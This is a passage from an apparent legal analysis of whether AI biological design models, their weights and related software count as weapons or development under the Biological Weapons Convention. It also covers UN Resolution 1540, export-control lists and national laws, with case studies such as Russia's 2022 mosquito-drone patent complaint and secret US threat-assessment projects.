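Lawyers who work on the laws of war have argued for more than a decade about whether code can be a weapon. The answer matters in practice because Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to check whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be lawful to use.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by an international group of experts, treats software as a means of cyber warfare if somebody uses, designs or intends it for a cyber attack, which it defines as an operation expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, later moved away from this view. In a 2019 article, he and Jeffrey Biller argued that code is neither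 a weapon nor a means of warfare, because it does not directly inflict harm, but that a cyber operation can be a method of warfare.

A related dispute is whether data is an "object" under the laws of war, which protect civilian objects from attack. Most of the Tallinn experts thought it was not, because nobody can see or touch it. Israel has taken much the same position, while France considers civilian data such as medical and banking records protected. Governments have not agreed on this even though many have published detailed legal positions, and they have not published such positions on software under the BWC.

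Lacking a physical form does not settle whether software is a weapon, since both sides of the cyber debate also consider what the code does and how directly it causes harm. By that standard, the control software in a sprayer resembles Stuxnet, because running it produces the physical effect. A protein model produces only a file, and causing harm with that file would take much more work.

In other respects, the comparison fails. The laws of war cover "methods" of warfare, a category broad enough to include a cyber operation even if the code is not a weapon. Article I of the BWC has no such category. If a program counts as a means of warfare under the 1977 treaty, a government must review it and may then use it lawfully. If a program falls under Article I, the government may not have it at all, which is a reason for more caution about reading its terms broadly. Malware can also be a weapon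 without a biological agent, whereas the second limb of Article I covers only items designed to use one.

### The patent for a mosquito drone

In 2022 Russia cited a design for a delivery device in a formal complaint under the treaty. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, accused the United States of sponsoring biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) gives a detailed history of the complaint. Zanders, who has advised the Belgian and EU delegations, regards the accusations as false.

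On 13 June Russia sent the United States a set of questions and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States answered that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable" and asked for legible copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting, a procedure the parties developed from Article V. The only earlier meeting of this kind, held in 1997 on Cuba's accusation about a crop pest, ended without a definite conclusion.

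The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that 89 parties took part in the new meeting, held on 26 August and from 5 to 9 September. They met in private, but states could have their papers published, as the Russian Federation did with *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022).

Most of Russia's case concerns the laboratories. Russia pointed to 422 storage units of cholera and 32 of anthrax at an institute in Odesa, and argued that the range and volume were hard to reconcile with peaceful purposes, which is an ordinary argument under the first limb. Russia also cited research on diseases in migratory birds and bats, and suggested that the animals "can be considered as delivery means". Even if an animal can be a means of delivery, a wild bird is not designed to use biological agents. The United States replied that the bird projects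 collected data on avian influenza.

The paper then discussed US patent 8,967,029, *Toxic mosquito aerial release system* (Calvert, 2015), which describes a remote-controlled drone with a container that holds a processor and a breeding bin for mosquitoes. Russia quoted the patent's statement that infections "could wipe out 100 percent of the enemy troops". A private individual invented the device, and a trust owned the patent. In a fact-check titled *False*, Priya (2022) found that the US government had not developed the device and found no evidence that anyone had deployed it.

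Russia argued that the patent covers a device for delivering a biological weapon. It said that American law does not allow a patent without "a complete description of the actual machine", so the container "has been developed" and manufacturers could produce it at short notice. Russia concluded that the invention fell under the duty in Article IV to prevent private violations.

A patent's description of a machine does not show that the machine exists. Russia's wording closely resembles a sentence in the US patent office's general guide for inventors, but that sentence requires only a description. An inventor must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The office does not normally ask to see a working model, and people often patent things that nobody has built.

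The United States defended the patent on a different ground, arguing that issuing a patent does not breach the BWC. Quinn (2022), in *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*, reports that Russia had asked about three patents in all. The United States replied that patents "do not confer a legal right or authorization to produce an invention" and only let their owners exclude other people from certain uses of it. It added that other parties, including Russia, had issued similar patents, and suggested that governments might discuss how to identify and handle such applications.

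Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological protection force, rejected this answer at a briefing on 19 September. According to TASS's *US dodges issue of patents on drones delivering biological weapons*, he repeated that American law requires "an actually existing device". He also acknowledged that the American delegation had cited US criminal penalties for developing biological weapons and had denied that the government condoned the inventors' claims.

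The meeting reached no consensus on its outcome. Russia then lodged the first complaint ever made under Article VI, and the Security Council discussed it on 27 October. According to the UN summary, the Russian ambassador raised the mosquito patent again, and Albania's representative wondered how the mosquitoes would tell Russians from Ukrainians. A UN disarmament official told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

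Russia wanted the Security Council to set up a commission of Council members that would report by 30 November. The proposal needed nine votes in favour. The UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022) records two in favour, three against and ten abstentions in the vote on 2 November. Only China voted with Russia. According to Zanders, some of the abstaining states firmly rejected the allegations, and others wanted to avoid setting a precedent. The dispute also damaged the review conference that began later that month. Zanders attributes the conference's failure to review the treaty to Russia, which blocked any mention of the consultative meeting or the Council's vote in the final document. In 2023 the United States declared the consultations "completed and closed".

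### Whether a design on paper is a means of delivery

Neither the consultative meeting nor the Council ruled on the patent. It was a small part of Russia's case, which most participants found unconvincing for other reasons, so their refusal to support Russia is not evidence of how they would classify a design on paper.

The two governments' arguments are more informative. Russia relied on a mistaken account of patent law to argue that the delivery device existed, which would have been unnecessary if it had thought that a description of the device was itself a prohibited means of delivery. The United States stressed that a patent does not give anyone permission to produce the invention, which makes sense if a breach would begin with making the device. Both governments therefore argued as if the physical device was what mattered. This is only modest evidence, because they were trying to win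 a dispute and not to interpret the treaty for general use. But it agrees with the ordinary meaning of "means of delivery", since a drawing of a drone cannot deliver anything.

If somebody had built the device to attack troops with infected insects, it would easily fit the second limb. The agent would be the germ inside the mosquito, so the doubts raised in the Cuban case about whether insects are biological agents would not matter. The drone would be equipment or a means of delivery, and the processor in its container, along with any software it ran, would be part of the prohibited device.

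Russia had a stronger argument than the one it relied on. A patent is supposed to contain enough detail for a skilled person to build the invention, so a good one leaves the builder much less work. The same would be true of an AI-generated blueprint for a spraying device. But if that were enough to make a description a means of delivery, patent offices and libraries would be holding prohibited items whenever they kept a sufficiently clear account of an old germ bomb. The second limb has no exception for peaceful purposes, so they could only argue that they hold the document for study. Even if a blueprint is not itself a means of delivery, a government that orders one for a weapon may be developing that weapon.

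An engineer still has to build what a patent describes, whereas finished software, such as the control program for a sprayer, may take only minutes to install. The patent dispute is therefore a closer precedent for an AI-generated blueprint than for software that is ready to run.

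## When using a model counts as developing a biological weapon

A government can breach Article I before it has any agent or weapon, because the article bans developing one. The article also bans producing, stockpiling, otherwise acquiring and retaining, but a state that does any of these either already has the agent or has it by the end. Development can go on for years without yielding an agent. An aircraft company is developing an airliner even when it has only drawings and simulations, and a drug company can be developing a malaria vaccine before it has chosen the molecule.

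In this ordinary sense, scientists who use an AI model to design a toxin for a weapon are already developing the toxin, even if neither the model nor the design file is a prohibited item. Interpreters also try to avoid readings that make a treaty's words redundant, and "develop" would add very little if it applied only once an agent existed, because by then the state would have produced the agent and would be retaining it.

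The word "otherwise" gives some support to a narrower reading, because it implies that developing and producing are ways of acquiring, and so nobody has developed an agent until they have one. This reading is grammatically sound, but a promise not to do something usually rules out being partway through it, just as a promise never to build a wall rules out having one half-built.

The Convention's texts in other languages don't change this much. The Russian text uses *razrabatyvat'*, an ordinary verb for working out a design, while the French *mettre au point* is closer to getting something into working order. Both verbs describe purposeful work on a particular product rather than the general study of disease.

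### Why research is missing from Article I

Article I does not mention research, and much of what people do with a design tool looks like research. The British draft of 1969 would have banned some research, but the American and Soviet drafters dropped the clause. Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* quotes an earlier British working paper that would also have opened suspicious research to international investigation.

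The British draft of 1969 banned producing and acquiring agents, as well as research "aimed at production", which is close to what an engineer would call development. It did not contain the verb "develop". The final text drops the research clause and adds "develop", so the drafters may have lifted the ban only for early research. This is a guess, since Leitenberg quotes no explanation from them, but it fits the wording at least as well as the idea that they meant to exempt everything before production.

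Diplomats have never agreed on where research ends and development begins. Leitenberg reproduces the definitions that the US National Science Foundation used in its statistics. They define applied research as seeking the knowledge required to meet a specific need, and development as using knowledge systematically to produce useful materials, devices or methods, including designing prototypes. By these definitions, using a model to learn what makes proteins toxic is research, and using it to design a toxin to a specification is development. The same scientist could do both in an afternoon. The definitions have no authority under the treaty, but they are close to how people normally use the words.

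Colonel David Huxsoll, a former head of the US Army's main laboratory for defence against infectious diseases, drew a more practical line for Congress in 1989. He said that basic research looks much the same whether the goal is a vaccine or a weapon, but that the work later diverges. Vaccine developers weaken the agent, while weapon developers make it more virulent, produce far more of it, and work on keeping it stable and spreading it. He said the convention clearly prohibited these weapon-making activities.

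Leitenberg considers drawing the line later, when someone experiments with combining an agent with a munition or a spraying device. That may be a good test for the second part of Article I, but it is too late for the first, which bans developing agents even if no one has begun work on a way to deliver them.

American policy has been more permissive towards research. A presidential order of November 1969 confined the US programme to defence but allowed "research into the offensive aspects" of biological agents where needed to develop defensive measures. According to Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, the United States interprets its treaty obligations in line with this order. The order is older than the treaty and is only one government's policy. It also permits offensive research only for defence, so it does not support the case of a government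 that studies agents in order to use them.

### Whether a state can break the ban on a computer alone

The best argument against applying "develop" to computer work is that Article I bans developing agents and toxins, not knowledge or capabilities, so someone must intend to make an agent or toxin before the ban applies. For example, a scientist who has a model rank ten thousand sequences is not developing ten thousand agents. The ban covers only agents and toxins whose type and quantity have no peaceful justification, and if nobody means to make one, there is no type or quantity to assess.

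This argument is stronger because a design still needs physical work, as both the InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) and Sundaram stress. Until somebody tests a design, it is a hypothesis, because nobody knows whether it describes a working agent. A treaty that banned hypotheses would regulate what scientists write in their notebooks.

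The reply is that there must be an intended agent, but it need not exist yet. If a government wants a toxin for a weapon, the toxin is the intended agent, and no quantity of it would be justified. The work counts as development even if the designs may fail, just as a weapons team whose first ten cultures die has still been developing a weapon. A military scientist who worked out in a notebook in 1976 how to alter a bacterium for his government's arsenal was surely developing one too. AI has increased the amount of work that people can do before they need a laboratory, which makes it more important that the ban cover that work. The treaty's aim of excluding biological weapons completely also supports this reading.

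The second argument is better, but the first limits it: somebody must intend that an agent will be made. The government can leave open which agent, as the drug company does with its malaria vaccine, but it must have decided to have one. A study that helps ministers decide whether they want a biological weapon is alarming, but it is not development. A plan to store the designs and make the agent only if war breaks out does count as development, because the parties promised "never in any circumstances" to develop one.

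A programme can therefore breach the treaty through work on a computer. With today's tools, that work alone would give a state an untested design and no weapon, but Article I bans developing agents, whether or not the effort succeeds.

The parties have come close to agreeing that the verbs in Article I cover steps toward a weapon. Under the draft declaration of 2001, which Pearson and Sims reprint, open-air experiments with pathogens harmful to humans are inconsistent with Article I, although "experiment" is not one of the article's five verbs. The conference never adopted the draft, and the experiments use living pathogens, so the draft only slightly supports the view that Article I covers work on a computer.

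### The American projects disclosed in 2001

The closest precedent is a dispute within the US government over three secret threat assessment projects, which studied what an enemy could do in order to plan a defence. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed the projects in the *New York Times*. In one of them, the CIA built a replica of a Soviet germ bomb.

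| Project | Agency | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | A replica of a small Soviet bomb, without a fuse, tested with harmless substitutes for germs |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | A small germ factory made from commercially available parts, which produced harmless substitutes |
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | A plan to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal |

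The CIA had first tried to find or buy one of the Soviet bombs, and built the replica when that failed. Its lawyers concluded that the treaty allowed the project because the intent was defensive. White House staff learned of the project only after it had begun. A White House lawyer led a review by several departments, which reached the same conclusion as the CIA's lawyers. Officials debated the question again after the tests and could not agree. A State Department official argued that the ban on developing weapons ruled out even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it.

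Enemark thinks the State Department official had the better case. He argues that "designed" in the second limb refers to how an object was engineered, not to what its user intends. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. In *Biological Threat Assessment*, Tucker gives the critics' practical reason for a strict rule. If a defensive purpose could excuse a delivery device, a cheating state could assemble all the components of a weapon and call the work defence.

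Statements attributed to James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, support both sides. Miller and colleagues report that he called the secret research, as they described it to him, "foolish, but not illegal". Enemark cites him as saying that the treaty was never meant to allow states to develop delivery devices for defensive purposes. The strict view fits the text better, and the missing fuse is a weak defence, since a state that is developing a bomb will usually have an incomplete one.

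The factory is more like the work people now do with AI. Officials wanted to know whether a terrorist could build such a plant from ordinary parts without anyone noticing. Safety researchers ask a similar question when they test how far an AI model would help an attacker. Enemark calls the factory's legality "at best questionable", because the Pentagon had assembled everything it needed except a dangerous germ, and he suggests the plant might count as equipment designed to use agents. But a fermenter grows agents rather than using them. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to "The Invisible Enemy"* reports that Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist who led a Federation of American Scientists group on biological weapons, considered both Pentagon projects permissible as defensive research. She seems right about the factory, because the Pentagon never intended to have a prohibited agent, and showing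 that somebody could make one is different from developing one.

The anthrax project did involve a dangerous agent. Russian scientists had reported in 1997 that their modified strain overcame Russia's anthrax vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon wanted to know whether it would defeat the vaccine given to American soldiers, but Russia had not sent the sample it promised. According to Leitenberg, the Army's own infectious disease laboratory had earlier decided against repeating the Russian work because it might infringe the treaty. Pentagon lawyers approved it. Enemark thinks the project was probably lawful, since the plan was to make a gram or less and the threat was already known.

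He is much stricter about agents that nobody is known to have. Creating one, he argues, "must presumptively contravene" Article I, because without evidence of a threat there is nothing to defend against. This matters for AI because a design tool is useful to a defence laboratory mainly for suggesting threats that have not yet appeared. The presumption is too strong as a reading of the treaty. Article I requires a protective or other peaceful purpose, not proof that an enemy already has the agent, and waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. The argument is more persuasive as a point about evidence. Tucker warns of "mirror-imaging", in which analysts assume that an enemy would solve a problem as they would. A laboratory that makes a new pathogen based on such a guess has a weak argument that it needed to.

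Neither Tucker nor Enemark objects in the same way to work on a computer. Tucker counts paper studies and computer models as threat assessment, but his complaint is about engineered pathogens. Enemark says that modelling a smallpox attack on a computer does not violate international law. His example, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated how a known virus would spread through a city, so it does not settle whether a laboratory may design a new virus.

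The American legal opinions are not strong evidence of what the treaty means. Lawyers for the agencies that wanted the work wrote some of them, and Tucker points out that each agency was responsible for policing its own compliance. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports few responses from other governments, and Leitenberg records brief defences of the United States by Germany and Australia and mild criticism from Iran and China. These responses fall far short of an agreement among the parties. But the dispute shows that officials on both sides thought a project could raise a question under Article I even when it had produced neither a dangerous germ nor a working weapon. They were arguing about physical objects, so the dispute is a useful precedent for unfinished weapons but a less certain one for files.

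### The same prompt for defence and for attack

Whether using a model counts as developing a biological weapon depends on the purpose of whoever does the work. Suppose a defence laboratory and a weapons laboratory ask the same model which variants of a toxin an existing antidote would fail to stop, and get identical lists. Only the weapons laboratory is developing something prohibited, because it is choosing an agent, while the defence laboratory is looking for gaps in the antidote.

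A record of prompts can be excellent evidence when scientists have asked for something with no peaceful use, but it doesn't help in this example. Investigators would have to find out who ordered the work, who received the list and what happened next. Huxsoll's account suggests that the defence laboratory should be testing better antidotes, while the weapons laboratory will eventually need to produce the toxin in quantity and find a way to spread it.

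This can be very hard to establish even with a cooperative witness. Leitenberg describes a Soviet project in which scientists put genes from a virus that causes brain inflammation into vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. The institute said it was making a new vaccine. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the organisation that ran much of the Soviet weapons programme, said the vaccine was a cover story for work on a smallpox weapon. Western laboratories were using very similar methods to make real vaccines. Leitenberg could not resolve the dispute from the two accounts alone.

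Suspicion is also an unreliable guide. Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto reviewed 329 biotechnology projects that the Pentagon funded between 1980 and 1986, and picked out 86 that seemed most explicitly offensive. They thought 23 of these could lead to agents that defeat vaccines. But anyone responsible for a vaccine needs to know what would defeat it. Leitenberg also could not find out what criteria Piller and Yamamoto had used.

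In Iraq, UN inspectors established a hostile purpose by combining evidence. When they first visited the Al-Hakam plant in 1991, Iraq told them that it made animal feed. The plant had guard towers and elaborate air filters, but some inspectors doubted for three years that it was a weapons plant. The case became persuasive when analysts showed that Iraq's explanations did not match the equipment and that only a weapons programme could account for all the evidence. A project that exists only on computers has no guard towers or air filters, so its orders, budgets and correspondence would matter more.

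A government could also claim a minor peaceful justification, which Raxter (2021), in *A Dangerous Loophole*, thinks would be enough under the ordinary meaning of "no justification". The question about the antidote is ambiguous enough that any competent official could supply one. But the peaceful purpose has to be genuine, and it does not excuse a second, hostile purpose. If a ministry uses the list to improve its antidote, that does not excuse also giving the list to a team that is choosing a toxin for a weapon.

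### Three cases

In the first case, a defence ministry trains a model to design agents for use in an attack. The ministry uses the model to generate designs and stores the most promising ones, but it does not make any of the agents.

The ministry has probably breached Article I by developing a prohibited agent. It wants an agent to attack people with, which is enough even if it has not decided which design to use. Choosing among the designs is development in the ordinary sense. Whether training the model also counts is less clear, because a model is a tool and not an agent, but aircraft companies count making special tools as part of developing an aircraft, and the same should apply here. The ministry could reply that it has done only research, which would be convincing if it were studying how toxins work in general, but not when it is selecting one for use.

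The work would not count as development if the ministry had not decided to have a weapon and had commissioned it only to find out whether AI made one feasible. India's government reviewed in 1971 whether to obtain biological weapons, and a review of that kind is not development. This defence would quickly become less credible if the ministry kept refining the designs after it had its answer.

In the second case, a defence laboratory uses a similar model to predict which new toxins an enemy might design, so that it can prepare antidotes and detectors. The laboratory makes none of the toxins.

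This is lawful, because the purpose is protective and the laboratory does not intend to have a prohibited agent. The work is also useful, because threat assessments can help governments decide which countermeasures to pay for (Petro and Carus 2005, *Biological threat characterization research*). Even the cautious American guidelines of December 1975, which Tucker quotes, allowed "vulnerability studies", though they did not expressly allow anyone to create new pathogens. Making one of the toxins to test an antidote would need a separate justification.

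The verdict would change if there were evidence that the laboratory was passing its predictions to people planning an attack. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that technically advanced states may use AI to advance work on biological agents "under a guise of compliance", and a laboratory like this one would be good cover for such work. Secrecy would be grounds for suspicion but not a breach in itself. A laboratory may have good reason not to publish a list of toxins that the current antidote doesn't work against.

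In the third case, a state keeps a very capable biological model on a government server. The state has not said what the model is for, and nobody has found a plan to use it for weapons.

The state has not breached Article I. It is retaining the model, but the ban on retaining applies only to agents, toxins and the items in the second limb, which don't include the model. Nor is the state developing an agent, because nobody intends to make one. The ability to develop a weapon can't be enough for a breach, since every country with a good vaccine industry has some of that ability. When American officials accused Cuba of biological weapons work in 2002, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said Cuba had the "capacity and capability" for such research. Leitenberg objected that this would probably be true of every country in Europe.

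A state may have a plan that it has not stated. The Soviet Union kept plants that it intended to switch to producing biological weapons in the run-up to a war. American and British visitors who saw three of them in 1993 found some equipment that could also have had civilian uses. An order to use the model to design agents in wartime would change the verdict, at least once staff had begun preparing to carry it out. They would then be working towards an agent that the state meant to have, and it would not matter that the model itself was unchanged.

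## Transfers, private developers and national law

Article I binds governments, but companies and universities build most biological design tools. The Convention affects these developers only through what it requires of their governments, mainly in Articles III, IV and X.

Under Article III, each party promises not to transfer the items specified in Article I "to any recipient whatsoever". Each party also promises not to assist, encourage or induce other states or international organisations, "in any way", to make or acquire those items. This second promise covers help that doesn't involve transferring a prohibited item, but only when the help goes to a state or international organisation.

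Under Article IV, each party must do whatever is necessary to "prohibit and prevent" anyone on its territory, or anywhere else under its control, from developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping the same items. Alexanian and colleagues list what the parties later agreed this involves, including criminal legislation and measures against terrorist use. Because Article IV covers development, a government must prohibit private groups from using a model to design a toxin for an attack, just as Article I forbids the government from doing so itself.

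In 2007, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide requires states to use all means reasonably available to them. It makes sense to read "prevent" in Article IV the same way, because the word cannot mean that a government must always succeed. A government that knew a local company was designing a toxin for an attack and did nothing would plainly be in breach. It is much less clear that Article IV requires governments to regulate design tools in general, because a government could argue that its criminal law is enough. The European Union has gone beyond criminal law in regulating AI. Chan and colleagues describe its rules on evaluating models and reporting incidents, but these apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, so they would not cover many specialised biological tools.

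Article X commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of agents and toxins. A model that helps people design vaccines easily fits that description. The Convention therefore promotes sharing such models more clearly than it restricts them.

### Whether supplying a model can be assistance

A design model isn't one of the items in Article I, so sending it abroad does not break the promise on transfers. But the promise not to assist covers any kind of help. If only prohibited items counted as help, that promise would add very little to the one on transfers. A government that sold an ordinary fermenter to a weapons programme, knowing what the programme would grow in it, would clearly be assisting the programme. So would a government that supplied a design model with the same knowledge, which means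 that supplying a model can be unlawful.

Helping a weapons programme design a toxin also helps it manufacture one, because the programme designs the toxin in order to make it. The supplier of a model could argue that helping only with design is allowed, since Article III refers to helping a state "manufacture or otherwise acquire" a weapon and leaves out "develop". This argument is stronger if the programme never makes anything. Even then, the supplier has probably broken its promise, because it assisted an effort to make a weapon, even though the programme stopped before making one.

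Almost anything useful in biology, including a textbook, could also help a weapons programme, so Article III would forbid much of the exchange that Article X promotes unless the supplier has to know something about the purpose. Article III does not mention knowledge, but it lists "assist" alongside "encourage" and "induce", which people normally do deliberately. This suggests that accidental help doesn't count as assistance. General international law supports this reading. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another state break the law is responsible if it knows the circumstances. The Commission's commentary also requires the helping state to intend to facilitate the breach.

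Requiring intent fits the BWC badly, because a government that sold a model to a weapons programme purely for money could say that it did not care whether the programme succeeded. Article III is better read as requiring knowledge, and as treating a supplier that deliberately avoids asking as having that knowledge. The supplier does not need to know which toxin the programme wants, but knowing only that someone might misuse the model is not enough.

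Governments will more often suspect misuse than know of it. In 2006 the parties called for measures, including effective export controls, to ensure that states authorise relevant transfers only when the intended use is lawful. A government that doubts a customer's story should therefore investigate before it approves the sale. A government does not breach Article III merely because a company's sales staff know of a customer's unlawful plans, unless the company is acting for the government or officials learn the facts and allow the sale.

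### A custom-built model

Suppose a foreign weapons programme hires a company to build a model that designs toxins for use in an attack. If the company's government arranged the contract, or licensed the model's export knowing its purpose, it has breached Article III. The customer's specification would be important evidence. If it listed properties that no medicine needs, officials who had read it could hardly claim not to know the model's purpose.

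If the company hid the deal, its government has not breached Article III, but Article IV may still apply. Employees who test the model by generating and ranking toxins for the customer are probably developing prohibited agents themselves, and Article IV requires their government to prohibit this. If they only build the tool and hand it over, the development takes place abroad, which the wording of Article IV does not cover.

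National export law can fill this gap. For example, *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons*, an export control regulation from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, forbids Americans to export an item without a licence if they know it will be used to design or develop biological weapons.

The treaty has another gap if the customer is a terrorist group. The promise on assistance, as worded, covers only help to states and international organisations, so a government that knowingly gave the model to a terrorist group would not breach it. The promise on transfers covers transfers to terrorists, but it doesn't cover the model. One could argue that the government was developing a weapon through the group, but that would depend on how closely it directed the group's work.

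### An open release

Suppose a university publishes the weights of a general protein model, and two years later a foreign weapons programme uses them to design a toxin. The foreign state has breached Article I, but the university's government has not breached Article III, because it did not make the transfer and did not know about the programme. If a government laboratory had published the weights, the release would be the state's own act, but the state would still lack the knowledge that a breach requires.

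The answer could change if the government knew that a particular weapons programme was waiting for the model and its laboratory published it anyway. The benefit to many other people would not obviously excuse helping a recipient whose plans the government knew. If the government learned of the misuse only later, leaving the weights online would probably not count as new assistance, since the programme already had a copy, but sending the programme an improved version would.

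A government that wants to prevent misuse of an open model has to act before its release. Chan and colleagues note that release decisions determine whether anyone can enforce safeguards later, and that people can defeat the methods developers use to lock weights. This supports some form of government review before especially dangerous models are released.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against relying on such restrictions. It compares model weights to encryption software rather than centrifuges, because people can distribute the files instantly, and warns that closing access would move the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. It prefers controls on computing hardware, but these suit the largest AI models better than biological design tools, some of which need little computing power. Article IV does not prescribe either policy, so neither openness nor prior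 review is in itself a breach.

### What Resolution 1540 adds

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds all UN members, including the eight states that are not parties to the BWC. It forbids states from providing "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop or acquire biological weapons. A government that gave terrorists a custom-built model would breach the resolution, even if it did not breach Article III.

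The resolution also requires every state to have and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, developing, transferring or using biological weapons, and from assisting or financing this. States must also establish "appropriate controls over related materials". A footnote defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that are covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement, or are on a national control list, and could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery.

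Unlike Article I, this definition mentions technology and design. It also depends on what a technology could be used for, not on why somebody made it. A protein model easily meets that part of the definition, but there is also the condition about treaties and lists. The resolution has no list of its own, so it requires controls on model weights only if another instrument already covers them. If one government added weights to its national list, the resolution would not clearly oblige other governments to do the same.

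Some of the controls would also be hard to apply to a file. States must take measures to "account for and secure" related materials, but nobody can count the copies of a model that people have downloaded. Chan and colleagues consider digital and biological items far harder to account for than the material in nuclear weapons.

### Export lists for software and technology

The most important list for biology comes from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate their export controls. Each member makes its own licensing decisions, and many countries outside the group use its lists.

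The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) has only one software entry. It covers software for certain DNA synthesisers that is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements" from digital sequence data. The United States adopted this control in October 2021 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021). The entry does not cover Evo 2, which seems to fit the quoted wording but was not designed for a synthesiser. If a manufacturer built a genome model into its machine's software, the entry would probably cover the combined product. The controls also exempt software in the public domain, so they do not cover a model that anyone can download and share without restriction.

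The Australia Group separately controls "technology" directly associated with the pathogens, toxins and equipment on its lists. It defines technology as specific information necessary for developing, producing or using them, and its definition of "development" includes design data. An unpublished file that describes how to make a listed toxin could therefore be controlled, although it is probably not a toxin under Article I. The weights of a general protein model are unlikely to qualify, because they are neither specific to a listed toxin nor necessary for making one. Weights that a company had tuned to work on one listed toxin are more likely to qualify. The controls exempt information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information that a patent application requires.

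Such items are hard to classify. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) report in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that AI assistants often misclassify products, even when given the legislation and control lists, because they fail to follow the many conditions and exceptions. These limitations are particularly significant for software and technology still in development.

Lists are also weaker when AI designs something new. The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) names 57 viruses or groups of viruses and 22 toxins or groups of toxins, and covers them whether they are natural, modified or synthesised from scratch. But a wholly new toxin is not on the list, so information about designing it is not associated with a listed toxin. Article I avoids this problem by banning agents and toxins according to their purpose.

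Governments partly solve this problem with catch-all rules, which apply to unlisted items when the exporter knows about a weapons purpose or the authorities warn of one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires exporters to get a licence for any item subject to US export regulations if they know it will be used to design or develop biological weapons anywhere in the world. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that such use is highly probable. The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, has a similar rule and treats sending software or technology electronically as an export. These rules would cover the private weights of the custom-built model. The American rule generally does not cover published weights, because US export regulations do not normally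 apply to published software and technology.

### Whether export controls reach model weights

The United States briefly listed AI model weights by name in its export controls. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. The rule used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations and exempted models with openly available weights, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Many biological tools would have fallen below that threshold. Durrani (2026), a hackathon paper, notes that such tools could still need a licence under a catch-all rule.

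The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule formally removed the listing for model weights on 19 November 2026. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

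A 2023 executive order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It required developers to report these models but not to obtain export licences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The US government has also restricted particular models without listing model weights. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. The stated concern was cyber security, not biology. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

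American officials have also cited design tools as a reason to control exports of laboratory equipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on laboratory instruments to address biotech risks* describes a rule on certain cell sorters and mass spectrometers, which officials justified partly by the risks of combining biotechnology with AI.

As of late 2026, neither the Australia Group's biological lists nor the US control list has an entry for AI model weights. The European Union bases its biological controls on the Australia Group's lists, so they do not name weights either. The Australia Group (2026) noted AI's benefits and risks at its June meeting, but its public statement announced no controls on AI models. For now, the main export controls on the weights of biological models are the catch-all rules, which depend on somebody knowing about or suspecting a weapons purpose.

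### Three national laws

Criminal law applies directly to the people who build and use design tools. American and British laws both ban developing biological weapons but define the prohibited items differently. Denmark also has a permit system, which could apply before anyone has committed a weapons offence.

| Law | Design file | Design tool | Control software in a germ sprayer |
|---|---|---|---|
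| US biological weapons statute | Probably not | No | Yes |
| UK Biological Weapons Act 1974 | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Denmark's 2008 biosecurity act | Possibly | Possibly | Probably |

The American statute defines a biological agent as a microorganism, an infectious substance or a "naturally occurring, bioengineered or synthesized component" of one. It must be capable of causing death, disease or certain other kinds of damage. The definition can include dangerous DNA, but a computer file does not cause such harm by itself. A delivery system must be "specifically designed to deliver or disseminate" an agent, toxin or carrier. That covers a germ sprayer and its built-in software but not an AI protein model.

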